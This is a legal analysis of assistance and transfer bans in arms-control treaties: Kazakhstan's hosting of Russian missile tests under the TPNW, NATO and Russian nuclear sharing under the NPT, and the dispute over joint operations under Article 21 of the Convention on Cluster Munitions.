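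Kazakhstan denied any breach. *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes its embassy in Brussels as saying that nobody was placing, testing or using nuclear weapons "or their indivisible parts" on Kazakh territory. The reply does not address assistance, but the phrase "indivisible parts" contains a legal argument. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone excludes a missile from its definition of a nuclear weapon if the missile is separable from the warhead. The TPNW does not define nuclear weapons and, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, does not mention means of delivery. If a missile is not part of a nuclear weapon, testing one is not obviously nuclear weapons development.

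The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor answered that intercontinental missiles are dedicated to carrying nuclear warheads and that "development" covers every step towards a working weapon. Its account of how states build nuclear forces is persuasive, and the Russian Defence Ministry itself said the launch had confirmed technical solutions for new strategic missiles. But drafters who wanted to cover missiles could easily have named them.

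Kazakhstan could hardly claim it didn't know about the tests, because under the lease the two governments agree on annual plans and testing schedules, as Rosa Hernández reports. It is less clear whether Kazakhstan's contribution was significant, because Sary-Shagan is only one of several places where Russia can aim its missiles. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor admitted in 2024 that some might debate this point, but it still judged Kazakhstan non-compliant that year, after another test in April.

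Article 16 would not have supported that finding. Russia is not a party to the TPNW, so its missile test did not breach the treaty, and Kazakhstan therefore did not help with a wrongful act.

The other parties do not seem to have held the tests against Kazakhstan. The watchdog had asked for the matter to come up at their meeting in late 2023 if Kazakhstan stayed silent, and at that meeting they confirmed Kazakhstan as president of the next one. The Marshall Islands, which lets the United States fire unarmed intercontinental missiles at Kwajalein Atoll, has not joined the treaty, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor suggests that possible friction with Washington may be one reason.

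The group judged Kazakhstan compliant for 2025 because no Russian intercontinental missile appeared to have landed at Sary-Shagan. Russia still leases the site and has been building another test base in Siberia that could take over such launches, but it does not appear to have used the new base yet.

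## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states to share

Kazakhstan's defence rested partly on the claim that a missile without its warhead is not a nuclear weapon. The United States and its NATO allies rely on a similar distinction under an older agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

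The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to "transfer" nuclear weapons. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in five allied countries and trains allied crews to use them. Whether this is lawful depends on when a transfer happens. It might be when a bomb moves to another country, when another country gains control of it, or only when its ownership changes.

### The promises in Articles I and II

Article I bars each nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". This covers governments, companies, armed groups and, most importantly in the 1960s, alliances. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would own and crew together. The first US draft of the treaty, in August 1965, banned transfers only into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for such a fleet. According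 to PIR Center (2025), a Russian research organisation, the Soviet Union insisted that non-nuclear states get no access to nuclear weapons in any form. The final wording rules out a jointly owned fleet.

The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a party cannot evade it by calling a bomb a tool for digging canals. But it does not mention missiles or aircraft, which is why American sales of Trident missiles to Britain do not break it.

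Article I separately bans the transfer of "control" over the weapons, "directly, or indirectly". A nuclear-weapon state would therefore break it by giving an ally the power to fire a bomb kept on its own territory, or by delivering a bomb through a middleman.

The last part of Article I bans assistance, using verbs that later treaties borrowed. The ban covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state may help another design a better warhead.

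In Article II, the non-nuclear states make matching promises. They may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever", so even accepting a bomb from a non-party would break the treaty. They also promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

### Help from a state without nuclear weapons

Article II does not forbid a non-nuclear state from helping others build nuclear weapons. Suppose a non-nuclear party with a good civil nuclear industry sends engineers to a non-party that is building a bomb. The sending state has made no weapon and received nothing, and the assistance ban in Article I does not bind it.

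Read literally, these two articles prohibit nothing that N has done. The drafters banned nuclear-weapon states from giving assistance but left that ban out of the next article. A lawyer would normally infer that the omission was deliberate.

The other reading starts from the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention requires a treaty's words to be interpreted in light of its object, and the NPT's object is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A party that helps P build a bomb is working against that object, so it can hardly claim to be performing the treaty in good faith. Supporters of this reading can also explain the omission by arguing that the drafters may have thought a second ban unnecessary, because P, if it were a party, would itself break Article II by receiving the help.

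That explanation fails for non-parties, which included many of the states with advanced nuclear programmes. In 1980 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 46 countries that had neither signed nor ratified the treaty, including India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. The literal reading seems to me to fit the words better, but the purposive reading gives other parties good grounds for protest.

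Article III(2) closes part of the gap, because it binds both nuclear and non-nuclear parties. No party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). N could not ship P unsafeguarded enrichment machines for P's power stations. But the paragraph covers goods but not engineers or advice. Taken literally, the phrase "for peaceful purposes" means it doesn't even cover machines that N sends openly for a bomb, though no government would want to defend that argument.

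### American bombs on allied aircraft

NATO's arrangements are older than the treaty. In the 1950s the United States gave allied armies artillery that could fire nuclear shells but kept the warheads in its custody unless the president ordered their release. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, notes that these "dual key" arrangements worried early proliferation experts more than the spread of equipment to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

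Modern nuclear sharing uses aircraft. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) lists Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the hosts of the American bombs. American forces keep custody of the bombs in peacetime, while allied air forces assign aircraft to carry them and train crews for the mission. In a war, the United States could authorise those crews to use the bombs. All NATO members except France also sit in the Nuclear Planning Group, which makes the alliance's nuclear policy.

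Hood, a specialist in disarmament law at the University of Auckland, separates four practices that people often discuss as one:

| Practice | Why it might break the treaty | Why it might be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing bombs in an allied country | To transfer can mean to move something from one place to another | It can also mean to hand over possession or control, which the host does not get |
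| Training allied crews | The crews may have access to the weapons | Access in an exercise may give them no real control |
| Planning together | A say in policy is a form of influence, and "control" can mean influence | Each ally is one voice among many and cannot decide alone |
| Handing bombs to allied crews in war | Control passes to a non-nuclear state | The treaty, on the American view, no longer applies |

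Hood concludes that ordinary methods of interpretation settle only the last of these, and settle it against NATO. For the other three, she finds that the words allow both readings, the negotiators disagreed, and nothing the parties have done since 1968 has resolved the matter.

The narrower meaning of "transfer", which excludes stationing weapons abroad, has some support beyond the dictionary definition. Four years after the NPT, Article IX of the ABM Treaty banned deployment abroad separately from transfer, which would have been unnecessary if "transfer" already covered deployment. But this is evidence only of how the United States and the Soviet Union used the word, because the NPT's other parties had no part in the ABM Treaty.

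### The American answers of 1967

Before accepting the treaty, West Germany wanted to know what the Soviet Union thought the draft allowed. On 18 January 1967 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered twelve questions from West German diplomats. He told them that Moscow would not be "enthusiastic about some of our interpretations" but had agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reconstructs the exchange from American and NATO records.

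The United States then reduced the twelve questions to four and wrote out its answers. According to these answers, the treaty did not cover delivery vehicles such as aircraft, as long as nobody transferred the warheads. It did not stop allies from consulting and planning together. It allowed the United States to deploy nuclear weapons on allied territory under American control, and it would no longer apply if governments decided to go to war. Finally, it would allow a future European federation to inherit the nuclear status of one of its members.

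Foster gave the questions and answers to the Soviet co-chairman of the Geneva talks, Alexei Roshchin, on 28 April 1967. Roshchin made no comment, and the Soviet delegation did not mention the answers or NATO's arrangements again during the negotiations. Washington had hoped for this. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had written that the United States would be "in a strong position" if Moscow did not challenge the American public interpretation.

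Roshchin's silence is good evidence of what the two governments understood. The Soviet Union had objected loudly to the Multilateral Force, so it would probably have objected to the answers if it had meant the treaty to end stationing. According to the American ambassador to NATO, the Soviet foreign minister had assured Rusk the year before that nuclear arrangements inside an alliance were for the allies to decide. Alberque thinks Moscow had lowered its aims by then and mainly wanted to deny West Germany peacetime access to nuclear weapons and the power to launch them on its own.

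But what two parties privately accepted does not determine the meaning of a treaty with 191 parties. The United States entered the answers in the congressional record on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, so governments that signed on the first day may never have seen them. An earlier legal study found sharing lawful, but Hood criticises it for relying on accounts of the American and Soviet talks and leaving out the views of the other negotiating states.

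### Whether the treaty lapses in war

If an American officer gives a pilot from a non-nuclear ally a nuclear bomb to drop, control over the bomb passes to that ally under almost any definition. The United States therefore has to argue that the treaty would no longer apply at that point.

Nothing in the NPT supports the view that it stops applying when war begins. Its preamble mentions war only as a danger to avert, and its articles do not suspend any duty when fighting starts. Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but only on three months' notice. War is the most obvious event of that kind, and the notice period would make little sense if the treaty lapsed as soon as fighting began.

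The claim is also vague about which wars count. Foster told the West Germans that Moscow agreed the treaty would not hold in a "general war", which suggests a conflict between the two alliances. The written answer referred more loosely to a decision to go to war, which might include fighting in one distant country. Under either version, it is hard to see why the treaty would lapse for the many parties that stayed out of the war.

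This matters in peacetime because the allied crews are training for the handover. A July 2024 report by two Chinese institutes argued that NATO sharing violates Articles I and II for this reason, describing it as a conditional transfer of control in wartime, combined with American help in peacetime that prepares the allies to take over. Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, cited Alberque's archival work and replied that the Chinese report repeated old and discredited arguments from a European campaign paper of 2000. Alberque's work supports NATO on stationing and planning. It does not support the wartime claim, because proof that Moscow once accepted a reading does not make that reading part of the treaty's text.

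### The critics and the weapons in Belarus

Many critics object to nuclear sharing without saying that it breaks the letter of the treaty. *2026 NPT Review Conference* (Oak, 2026) collects their statements. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, told a preparatory meeting in 2025 that sharing runs "contrary to the principles and objectives of the Treaty". South Africa had called the deployments incompatible with the treaty's spirit and objectives, "if not the letter". Egypt cited the preamble, which refers to the security of all peoples, to argue that states under an ally's nuclear protection cannot be in full compliance.

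China has made the strongest demands. In an April 2025 paper, it asked the nuclear-weapon states to bring home the weapons they deploy abroad, and asked their allies not to start or upgrade any sharing arrangement. The United States replies that protected allies have less reason to build their own bombs, so the arrangements serve the treaty's aim. The Netherlands, which hosts such weapons, considers the arrangements consistent with its obligations.

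Russia long described NATO's arrangements as a breach of Articles I and II, but later copied them in Belarus. In February 2022 Belarus adopted a new constitution that removed a ban on nuclear weapons on its territory. President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would place short-range nuclear weapons there, and Russian forces began training Belarusian personnel in April. Putin reported the first delivery of warheads in June, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the transfers were complete. Putin argued, in remarks quoted by Hood, that the Americans had done the same with their allies for decades and that Russia would act "without violating our obligations".

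NATO governments have difficulty answering this from the treaty's text. Several of them argued in 2026 that their arrangements predate the NPT. That argument would have been decisive under START I, which exempted existing arrangements, but the NPT has no such exemption. The age of NATO's arrangements helps to show what some signatories expected, but a definition of "transfer" that permits American bombs in Germany also permits Russian ones in Belarus. Russia, in turn, cannot consistently call the American deployments illegal while defending its own by comparison with them.

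In March 2026, France announced a different arrangement, a policy of "forward deterrence". According to Oak, allies could take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory. The French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons. If French crews fly French aircraft, no allied pilot would receive a bomb, so France avoids the hardest legal problem in the NATO model. The French plan would be unlawful only under the widest meaning of "transfer", which includes simply moving a weapon across a border.

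### The Review Conference of 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They could have used such a document to address the meaning of Articles I and II, but the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row that failed to adopt a substantive one.

The drafts became weaker over the weeks. The second version, of 13 May, noted "ongoing discussion regarding longstanding and evolving nuclear weapons sharing" and encouraged dialogue on Articles I and II. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quotes this text and reports that several NATO states opposed even this wording, and that some wanted the document to praise sharing for preventing proliferation. The third revision contained only a non-committal reference to "existing and evolving" arrangements (Sethi and Samudra 2026).

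The final draft dropped the subject, including language expressing concern about possible new arrangements, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the last day, Elbahtimy (2026) explains that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed topics on which he thought no wording could bridge the differences. Many non-nuclear states blamed lobbying by the nuclear powers.

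The main obstacle at the conference was a paragraph about Iran, not sharing. The paragraph on sharing had already been cut when Viet decided not to put the draft to the parties, so even a successful conference would have left the meaning of "transfer" unchanged. The next conference is due in 2031.

### When manufacture begins

The other disputed word was "develop", in a paragraph declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II forbids a party to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and to seek help in making them. It does not mention developing them, so the paragraph would have described Iran's duty more broadly than the treaty does. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Washington insisted on keeping a reference to Iran and Tehran refused it.

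The treaty does not specify when manufacture begins. If it begins at final assembly, a state could lawfully make every part of a bomb as long as it did not assemble them. If it begins with the first useful step, a civil enrichment plant could be a breach, even though Article IV protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

Foster gave the US Senate the best-known answer in July 1968. Under what are now called the Foster criteria, an activity is judged by its purpose, and facts showing that the purpose is to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype counts as manufacture, as does producing components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a civil programme is not in itself a breach if the work is under safeguards.

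The criteria are sensible, and they cover the boxes of parts. But they work best late in a programme, when a state makes something that only a bomb needs. Before that, inspectors have to judge a government's purpose from equipment that would look much the same in a civil programme. The American delegate said in 2026 that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, and Iran says its programme is peaceful. The criteria define what the two sides dispute, but they are one government's explanation to its own legislature, and no other party has to accept them.

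Article I uses the same word when it bars nuclear-weapon states from helping a non-nuclear state "manufacture" weapons. If an activity counts as manufacture only when its purpose is to make a weapon, help with a power station is lawful even if it trains engineers who could later work on a bomb.

### India in 1974 and 2008

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use it for peaceful purposes. The Indian government described the test as a peaceful explosion. Alberque records that India had proposed allowing such explosions during the NPT negotiations and that the Soviet Union opposed the proposal.

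The NPT did not cover this case. India had not joined, so Article II did not bind it. Canada was a party by 1974, but as a non-nuclear state it had never promised not to help other states build nuclear weapons, and it had supplied the reactor long before Article III(2) existed.

Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that agrees on rules for nuclear trade. From 1992, its members would sell nuclear goods to a non-nuclear state only if all of that state's nuclear facilities were under safeguards. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India, which agreed to put its civil reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones outside.

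The exemption did not conflict with Article III(2), which requires safeguards on the supplied or resulting material, not on the whole country. Whether it conflicted with Article I is harder to settle. Despite its bombs, India is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, so the nuclear-weapon states may not assist it "in any way" to make more. Critics argued that imported fuel would indirectly help India do so, because India had little uranium of its own and every tonne it bought for power stations would free a tonne of domestic uranium for weapons.

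Supporters replied that India could not lawfully use any of the imported fuel in bombs, and that inspectors would see more of its programme than before. Foster's test supports their position, because the purpose of the sales was to generate electricity. The sales are harder to defend under the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's test for assistance, which is a significant contribution made with knowledge of its effect. Even under that test, critics would have to show that India built more bombs because of the imports, and without them it might still have put its weapons ahead of its power stations.

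The gap in Article II matters here too. Canada and Kazakhstan have both since sold uranium to India. If those sales helped India make weapons, an American or Russian sale on the same terms would break Article I, but the Canadian and Kazakh sales would not.

### What would settle it

The parties could agree on a definition of "transfer", but the states that share weapons can block consensus. Amending the treaty would be no easier, because all five nuclear-weapon states would have to approve the change. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The opinion would not be binding, but it might well discredit the claim that the treaty lapses in war.

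Hood advises critics to stop arguing about Articles I and II and to rely on Article VI, in which the parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that nuclear sharing has come to violate that promise, though it did not in 1968. Her argument does not depend on the meaning of "transfer", but Article VI does not mention stationing either, and the host governments would answer that they remain willing to negotiate.

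New wording could settle questions that interpretation has left open. The TPNW bans its parties from allowing nuclear weapons to be stationed on their territory, so a host state could not join and then argue about what counts as a transfer. Drafters who wanted to permit sharing could instead name the hosts, require the owner to keep control of the weapons, and say whether that requirement still applies in war. They could also define "manufacture" to include making any component on an agreed list of parts that only a bomb needs, which would make the clearest part of Foster's answer binding. The simplest change would be to apply the assistance ban to every party, so that it covered N's engineers.

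## Fighting alongside states that use a banned weapon

A ban on assistance is hardest to keep in wartime, when a party's troops may depend on an ally that has not joined the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties "under any circumstances" to help anyone use the weapons, but Article 21 lets them join military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Britain, Canada and Australia have argued that this permission overrides the ban. Human Rights Watch and most governments that have taken a clear position argue that the ban still applies during joint operations.

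### The negotiation of Article 21

The Mine Ban Treaty has nearly the same assistance ban but no article on joint operations. Its parties dealt with the problem through national declarations, which *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* (Docherty, 2009) surveyed for Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. At least 43 parties declared that they would take no part in planning or carrying out the use of mines in joint operations. Many also pledged not to accept rules of engagement that allow mines, ask an ally to lay them, or knowingly benefit from mines that an ally had laid. Eight parties set looser limits for themselves. Australia, for example, declared in 1999 that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation" in a forbidden act.

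During the cluster munitions talks, American allies wanted more than declarations. In February 2008 twelve governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, circulated a paper on interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together. The allies repeated their fear that soldiers would be prosecuted for accidental help, and argued that non-parties were more likely to use cluster munitions than to use landmines. Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela opposed a separate article on interoperability, but the negotiators added Article 21 at the final stage, in Dublin in May 2008.

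The United States stayed out of the talks but tried to influence them, according to a 2011 fact sheet from the Cluster Munition Monitor. The Monitor, which does research for an alliance of campaign groups called the Cluster Munition Coalition, drew on American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had released.

### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires each party to encourage non-parties to join the convention. Paragraph 2 adds duties towards non-parties that a state might fight beside. The party must notify their governments of its own obligations, promote the convention's norms and make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Docherty found no comparable duties in at least six earlier treaties with assistance bans. The duty to discourage covers only use, so a party doesn't have to urge an ally to stop producing or storing the weapons, though promoting the convention's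 norms might amount to doing so.

Paragraph 3 allows parties, their military personnel and their nationals to engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that "might engage" in activities forbidden to a party. This applies notwithstanding "the provisions of Article 1", which contains all the convention's main bans, including the one on assistance.

Paragraph 4 limits the permission. It lists four things that paragraph 3 does not authorise a party to do:

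- develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions;
- "itself stockpile or transfer" them;
- "itself use" them;
- "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

The list does not mention assistance. The dispute is about whether the negotiators left it out because it was lawful in joint operations or because Article 1 already forbade it.

### The case that the ban always applies

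Docherty reads paragraph 3 as confirming that a party may take part in a joint operation even if its partner might use cluster munitions. Most parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had already accepted this for landmines. On this reading, the word "notwithstanding" only prevents the argument that merely joining a coalition breaks Article 1. Nothing in paragraph 3 permits a party to help with a cluster munition attack.

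Paragraph 2 supports this reading. A government that picks the targets for an ally's cluster munitions is hardly making its best efforts to stop the ally from dropping them. If paragraph 4 were a complete list of forbidden acts, a party could also guard the ally's stockpile and carry the weapons to the front. Human Rights Watch compares such help to loading and aiming a gun for someone else to fire. Allowing it would defeat the treaty's stated aim of ending the suffering from cluster munitions "for all time".

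Some governments said much the same when they adopted the text. Iceland said that paragraph 3 should not entitle parties "to avoid their specific obligations", and Norway said that Article 21 "does not create loopholes".

Human Rights Watch also relies on the words "in accordance with international law" in paragraph 3. It reads them as a reference to the Vienna Convention's rule that a treaty should be interpreted in light of its purpose. This argument is weaker, because that rule applies to every treaty, whether or not the text mentions it. The phrase more naturally means that joint operations must respect the laws of war.

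### The case for an exception

Lawyers normally write "notwithstanding Article 1" to permit something even if Article 1 would otherwise forbid it. In March 2010 Dutch ministers told their parliament that paragraph 3 was an exception to Article 1, and paragraph 4 was an exception to paragraph 3. Canada stated in 2011 that it had adopted the convention on the understanding that paragraph 4 "expressly and fully delineates" the acts forbidden in joint operations.

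The specific wording of paragraph 4 supports the governments' position more than its general structure does. A party may not "itself" use or stockpile the weapons, which seems to separate the party's own acts from those of an ally it is helping. The ban on requests is even harder to explain on the strict reading, because it covers only cases where the party has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. If the ban on assisting and encouraging applied in full, any request for a cluster munition strike would be unlawful, and the drafters would have had no reason to include that limit.

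Supporters of the exception also argue that it serves the treaty's purpose. A witness told the Canadian parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that Article 21 was "a necessary transition provision". The witness argued that it let states such as Canada join while they still had to work with non-parties, and that each new member brought a universal ban closer. The United Kingdom (2026) made the same argument in Geneva on 1 July, saying that a number of parties might not have joined without Article 21.

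That claim is plausible but impossible to check. Many of the same governments joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no such article, and went on fighting beside the United States. They could reply that the risk to their soldiers was greater with cluster munitions, because American forces were more likely to use them than mines.

The charge that the exception makes Article 21 incoherent can also be answered, because a duty to make best efforts is not a duty to succeed. A government can urge an ally not to use cluster munitions, fail, and still have to supply fuel or intelligence to an operation in which its own troops are fighting.

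### The Irish position

Ireland, which hosted and presided over the Dublin conference, took a position between the two. Under its 2008 law, a person who assists with a forbidden act during a joint operation with a non-party commits no offence, unless the person expressly requests cluster munitions when the choice of weapon is theirs alone. Read alone, the law adopts the exception, but in March 2009 the Irish government said the provision was meant to protect people whose help was unintended or only remotely connected to the forbidden act. It said deliberate assistance would be inconsistent with the state's duty to discourage the use of cluster munitions.

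Ireland thus separates the soldier's risk of prosecution from the state's duty under the treaty. This fits the reason allied governments gave in Dublin. They feared prosecution for accidental help, and that fear justifies an exception for accidents but not for deliberate help. Docherty records that some governments that pressed for Article 21 later told Human Rights Watch informally that even deliberate help was lawful.

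The Irish position still does not explain why paragraph 4 forbids a party to request cluster munitions only when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. It also relies on intent, which Article 21 does not mention. But it gives some effect to both "notwithstanding" and the duty to discourage, and does so better than either of the other readings.

### Five acts under the two readings

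| Act | If the assistance ban always applies | If Article 21 makes an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling an ally's bomber | Unlawful if the party knows that the flight will drop cluster munitions | Lawful |
| Planning operations together | Lawful in general, but unlawful for attacks with cluster munitions | Lawful |
| Calling in a strike | Unlawful to ask for cluster munitions | Unlawful only if the party alone controls the choice of weapon |
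| Hosting an ally's stockpile | Unlawful | Lawful if it counts as "military cooperation" |
| Allowing transit | Unlawful | Lawful if it counts as "military cooperation" |

The two readings differ least on refuelling. Human Rights Watch objects to refuelling vehicles that carry cluster munitions, and the same reasoning would cover a bomber. But a tanker crew often won't know what an ally's aircraft is carrying. Unknowing help would rarely count as assistance under the usual tests, so the readings conflict only when someone has told the crew or its commanders about the weapons on board.

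Joint planning is harder, because officers in a shared headquarters know much more. Australia's defence department said in 2011 that its proposed law would let Australian personnel help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, and supply intelligence and logistics for it. On the strict reading, an Australian officer could plan the advance but would have to leave when the staff began planning the cluster strikes. The Dutch government chose to attach national reservations to its participation if the rules of engagement allowed the weapons.

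Suppose a British platoon under fire radios for air support and an American aircraft responds. If the platoon asks only for help and the pilot chooses the weapon, the platoon has probably done nothing wrong on either reading. If it asks for cluster munitions by name, the request is unlawful on the strict reading. On the other reading, the request is unlawful only if Britain had exclusive control over the choice of weapon, which it hardly ever would, because the pilot or an American commander could refuse. Paragraph 4's only rule about asking others to use the weapon would therefore almost never apply, which is a good reason to doubt that the list is complete.

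The argument for an exception is weakest for stockpiles and transit. A government that lets an ally build an ammunition depot has time to ask what the depot will contain, so accidental help is not a concern. Supporters of the exception have to rely on the words "military cooperation", which could cover arrangements made in peacetime. The United States took this view in a December 2008 cable to Afghanistan, reading "military cooperation and operations" to include preparations for future operations and the transit, storage and use of cluster munitions on a party's territory. The United States is not a party, so its view does not count as practice under the treaty, but it used the cable to tell an ally what it expected.

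Section 8 of Britain's Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 lets a minister authorise visiting forces from states outside the treaty to possess cluster munitions on British territory or move them through it. The government told the House of Lords in January 2011 that it had made no such arrangements (Hansard, 2011). In the same exchange, a peer who welcomed the removal of all cluster munitions from the United Kingdom asked about stockpiles on Diego Garcia, a British territory in the Indian Ocean. The campaign group Article 36 asked for Parliament to be able to scrutinise any future authorisation (*Briefing for UK Parliamentarians on cluster munitions*, 2011).

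### National positions

The Cluster Munition Monitor's count in 2011 favoured the strict reading. At least 17 parties and signatories broadly agreed that Article 21 did not permit help with forbidden acts, and only Australia, Canada and Britain openly disagreed. Eight more, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden, took positions that the Monitor called ambiguous. The Monitor put the Netherlands in this group even though Dutch ministers had described paragraph 3 as an exception, so its count may understate the opposition.

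The strict view also places little practical burden on some of the states that hold it. Ghana, Malawi and the Holy See, for example, are unlikely to have officers on an American planning staff. The governments that claim the exception are among those most likely to need it. The count shows that the exception is a minority view, but it is weaker evidence of what governments do when an ally asks for help.

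Canada's government was divided. Earl Turcotte, who had led its delegation in the negotiations, resigned in March 2011 over the draft law to implement the convention, which he thought would let Canada "aid and abet" the use of cluster munitions. The Monitor believed this disagreement had delayed ratification. Turcotte's objection is useful evidence against the official reading because he knew what Canada had sought in Dublin. But a government may still read a text differently from its negotiator.

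The British government defended its reading in the House of Lords on 9 June 2025 (Hansard, 2025). The Conservative peer Lord Godson cited the work of Human Rights Watch and Harvard and asked whether the government was certain that their interpretation was wrong and gave no basis for a legal challenge to British forces. Lord Collins, the minister, said he was satisfied. He said British forces had operated with all their allies, including in combat, since the convention came into force, and that the 2010 Act gave their personnel a defence. Lord Browne, a Labour peer, read out paragraph 3 and asked whether that was the answer, and Collins agreed.

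Paragraph 3 allows Britain to fight alongside non-parties, which nobody disputes, but it does not settle whether British troops may help an ally fire cluster munitions. The 2010 Act doesn't settle this either. It gives soldiers a defence in British courts, but a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty. In a written answer of 12 May 2025, Collins had listed what the government considered forbidden to British personnel: using, producing or transferring the weapons, and expressly requesting their use where Britain had exclusive control. He did not mention assistance.

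Peers also raised the duty to discourage. Lord Callanan asked whether the government had made formal representations to its closest allies. Collins replied "Absolutely", but he named no ally and then described mine clearance in Angola. A party that claims a wide freedom to cooperate under paragraph 3 would have a stronger case if it could show what it had done under paragraph 2.

### American shipments to Ukraine

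The dispute over transit became less theoretical when the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine, reportedly between July 2023 and April 2024. Neither country is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The dates come from the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)*, which the presidency of its review conference issued on 26 June 2026. The document records concern over allegations that cluster munitions passed through the territory of parties, but does not name those parties.

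Suppose one of the shipments had crossed Germany, which hosts American bases and has banned transit in its own law. On the strict reading, Germany would have broken the convention if it knew about the cargo and let it through. On the other reading, Germany would have to show that the shipment was part of "military cooperation" with the United States. Germany could argue this, but the shipment was meant to give the weapons to a third country, and no German soldier would have been fighting beside the Americans. Of the reasons allies gave for Article 21, only the need to keep working with the United States would apply.

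The parties have not formally pursued the allegations. The June draft stressed the importance of assessing them, but recorded that nobody had raised a compliance concern under Article 8, the convention's procedure for such questions. The next draft, of 17 July, no longer mentioned transit in its section on membership.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. According to the July draft of the Convention on Cluster Munitions document, no state had previously withdrawn from a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Five NATO members that border Russia also announced in 2025 that they intended to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The UK parliamentary question *Ottawa Convention* (2025) lists them as Poland, Finland, Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia. Of the five, only Lithuania had ever joined the cluster munitions treaty.

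The main argument for leaving was defence against Russia. Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that Ukraine, as a non-party, had been free to use cluster munitions in 2022 and that this had not deterred the Russian invasion. It added that no government had argued in 2008 that the ban should last only until a state felt compelled to use the weapons. Article 20 prevents a party in an armed conflict from withdrawing until the conflict ends. This protects the ban in wartime but also gives a government that expects war a reason to leave beforehand.

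Article 21 lets parties fight alongside allies that may use cluster munitions, but paragraph 4 still forbids parties to acquire or use the weapons themselves. So it could not have kept Lithuania in the treaty if the government wanted cluster munitions for its own army. In April 2025, after Lithuania had left, 23 of NATO's 32 members were still parties, so most of the alliance has found the arrangement workable. The withdrawals therefore don't show that Article 21 is too narrow, or that a stricter version would have driven more members away.

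### Ways to end the dispute

The parties could agree at one of their meetings on how to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement between all the parties on what a treaty means is considered alongside its text. The June 2026 draft came close to proposing such an agreement, in a sentence stating that the parties' repeated condemnations of use by any actor had reinforced "normative clarity under Article 1 over interpretative ambiguity under Article 21". Britain objected that this appeared to undermine Article 21, and the July draft left the sentence out. Before the first review conference in 2015, Britain had similarly proposed weaker language on condemning use, according to The Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

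The July draft did refer to a broader duty, an obligation to discourage non-parties "in every possible way" from producing, stockpiling, transferring and using cluster munitions, whereas paragraph 2 requires only best efforts to discourage use. If the parties adopted that sentence, a lawyer could argue that they now understood the duty more strictly, and that helping with a transfer was incompatible with it. The review conference met in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026 and unanimously adopted a review report, a political declaration and an action plan (VietnamPlus, *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*). Documents that need everyone's agreement are unlikely to include a reading of Article 21 that Britain rejects.

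A government that holds the strict view could instead raise a specific case under Article 8, such as a known shipment or depot. The host would then have to state whether it was relying on paragraph 3 and on what facts. This would give a clearer answer than another general debate, but it would mean publicly accusing a friendly government. A prosecution in Britain would be less useful, because the court would mainly have to interpret the defence in the 2010 Act, not the convention.

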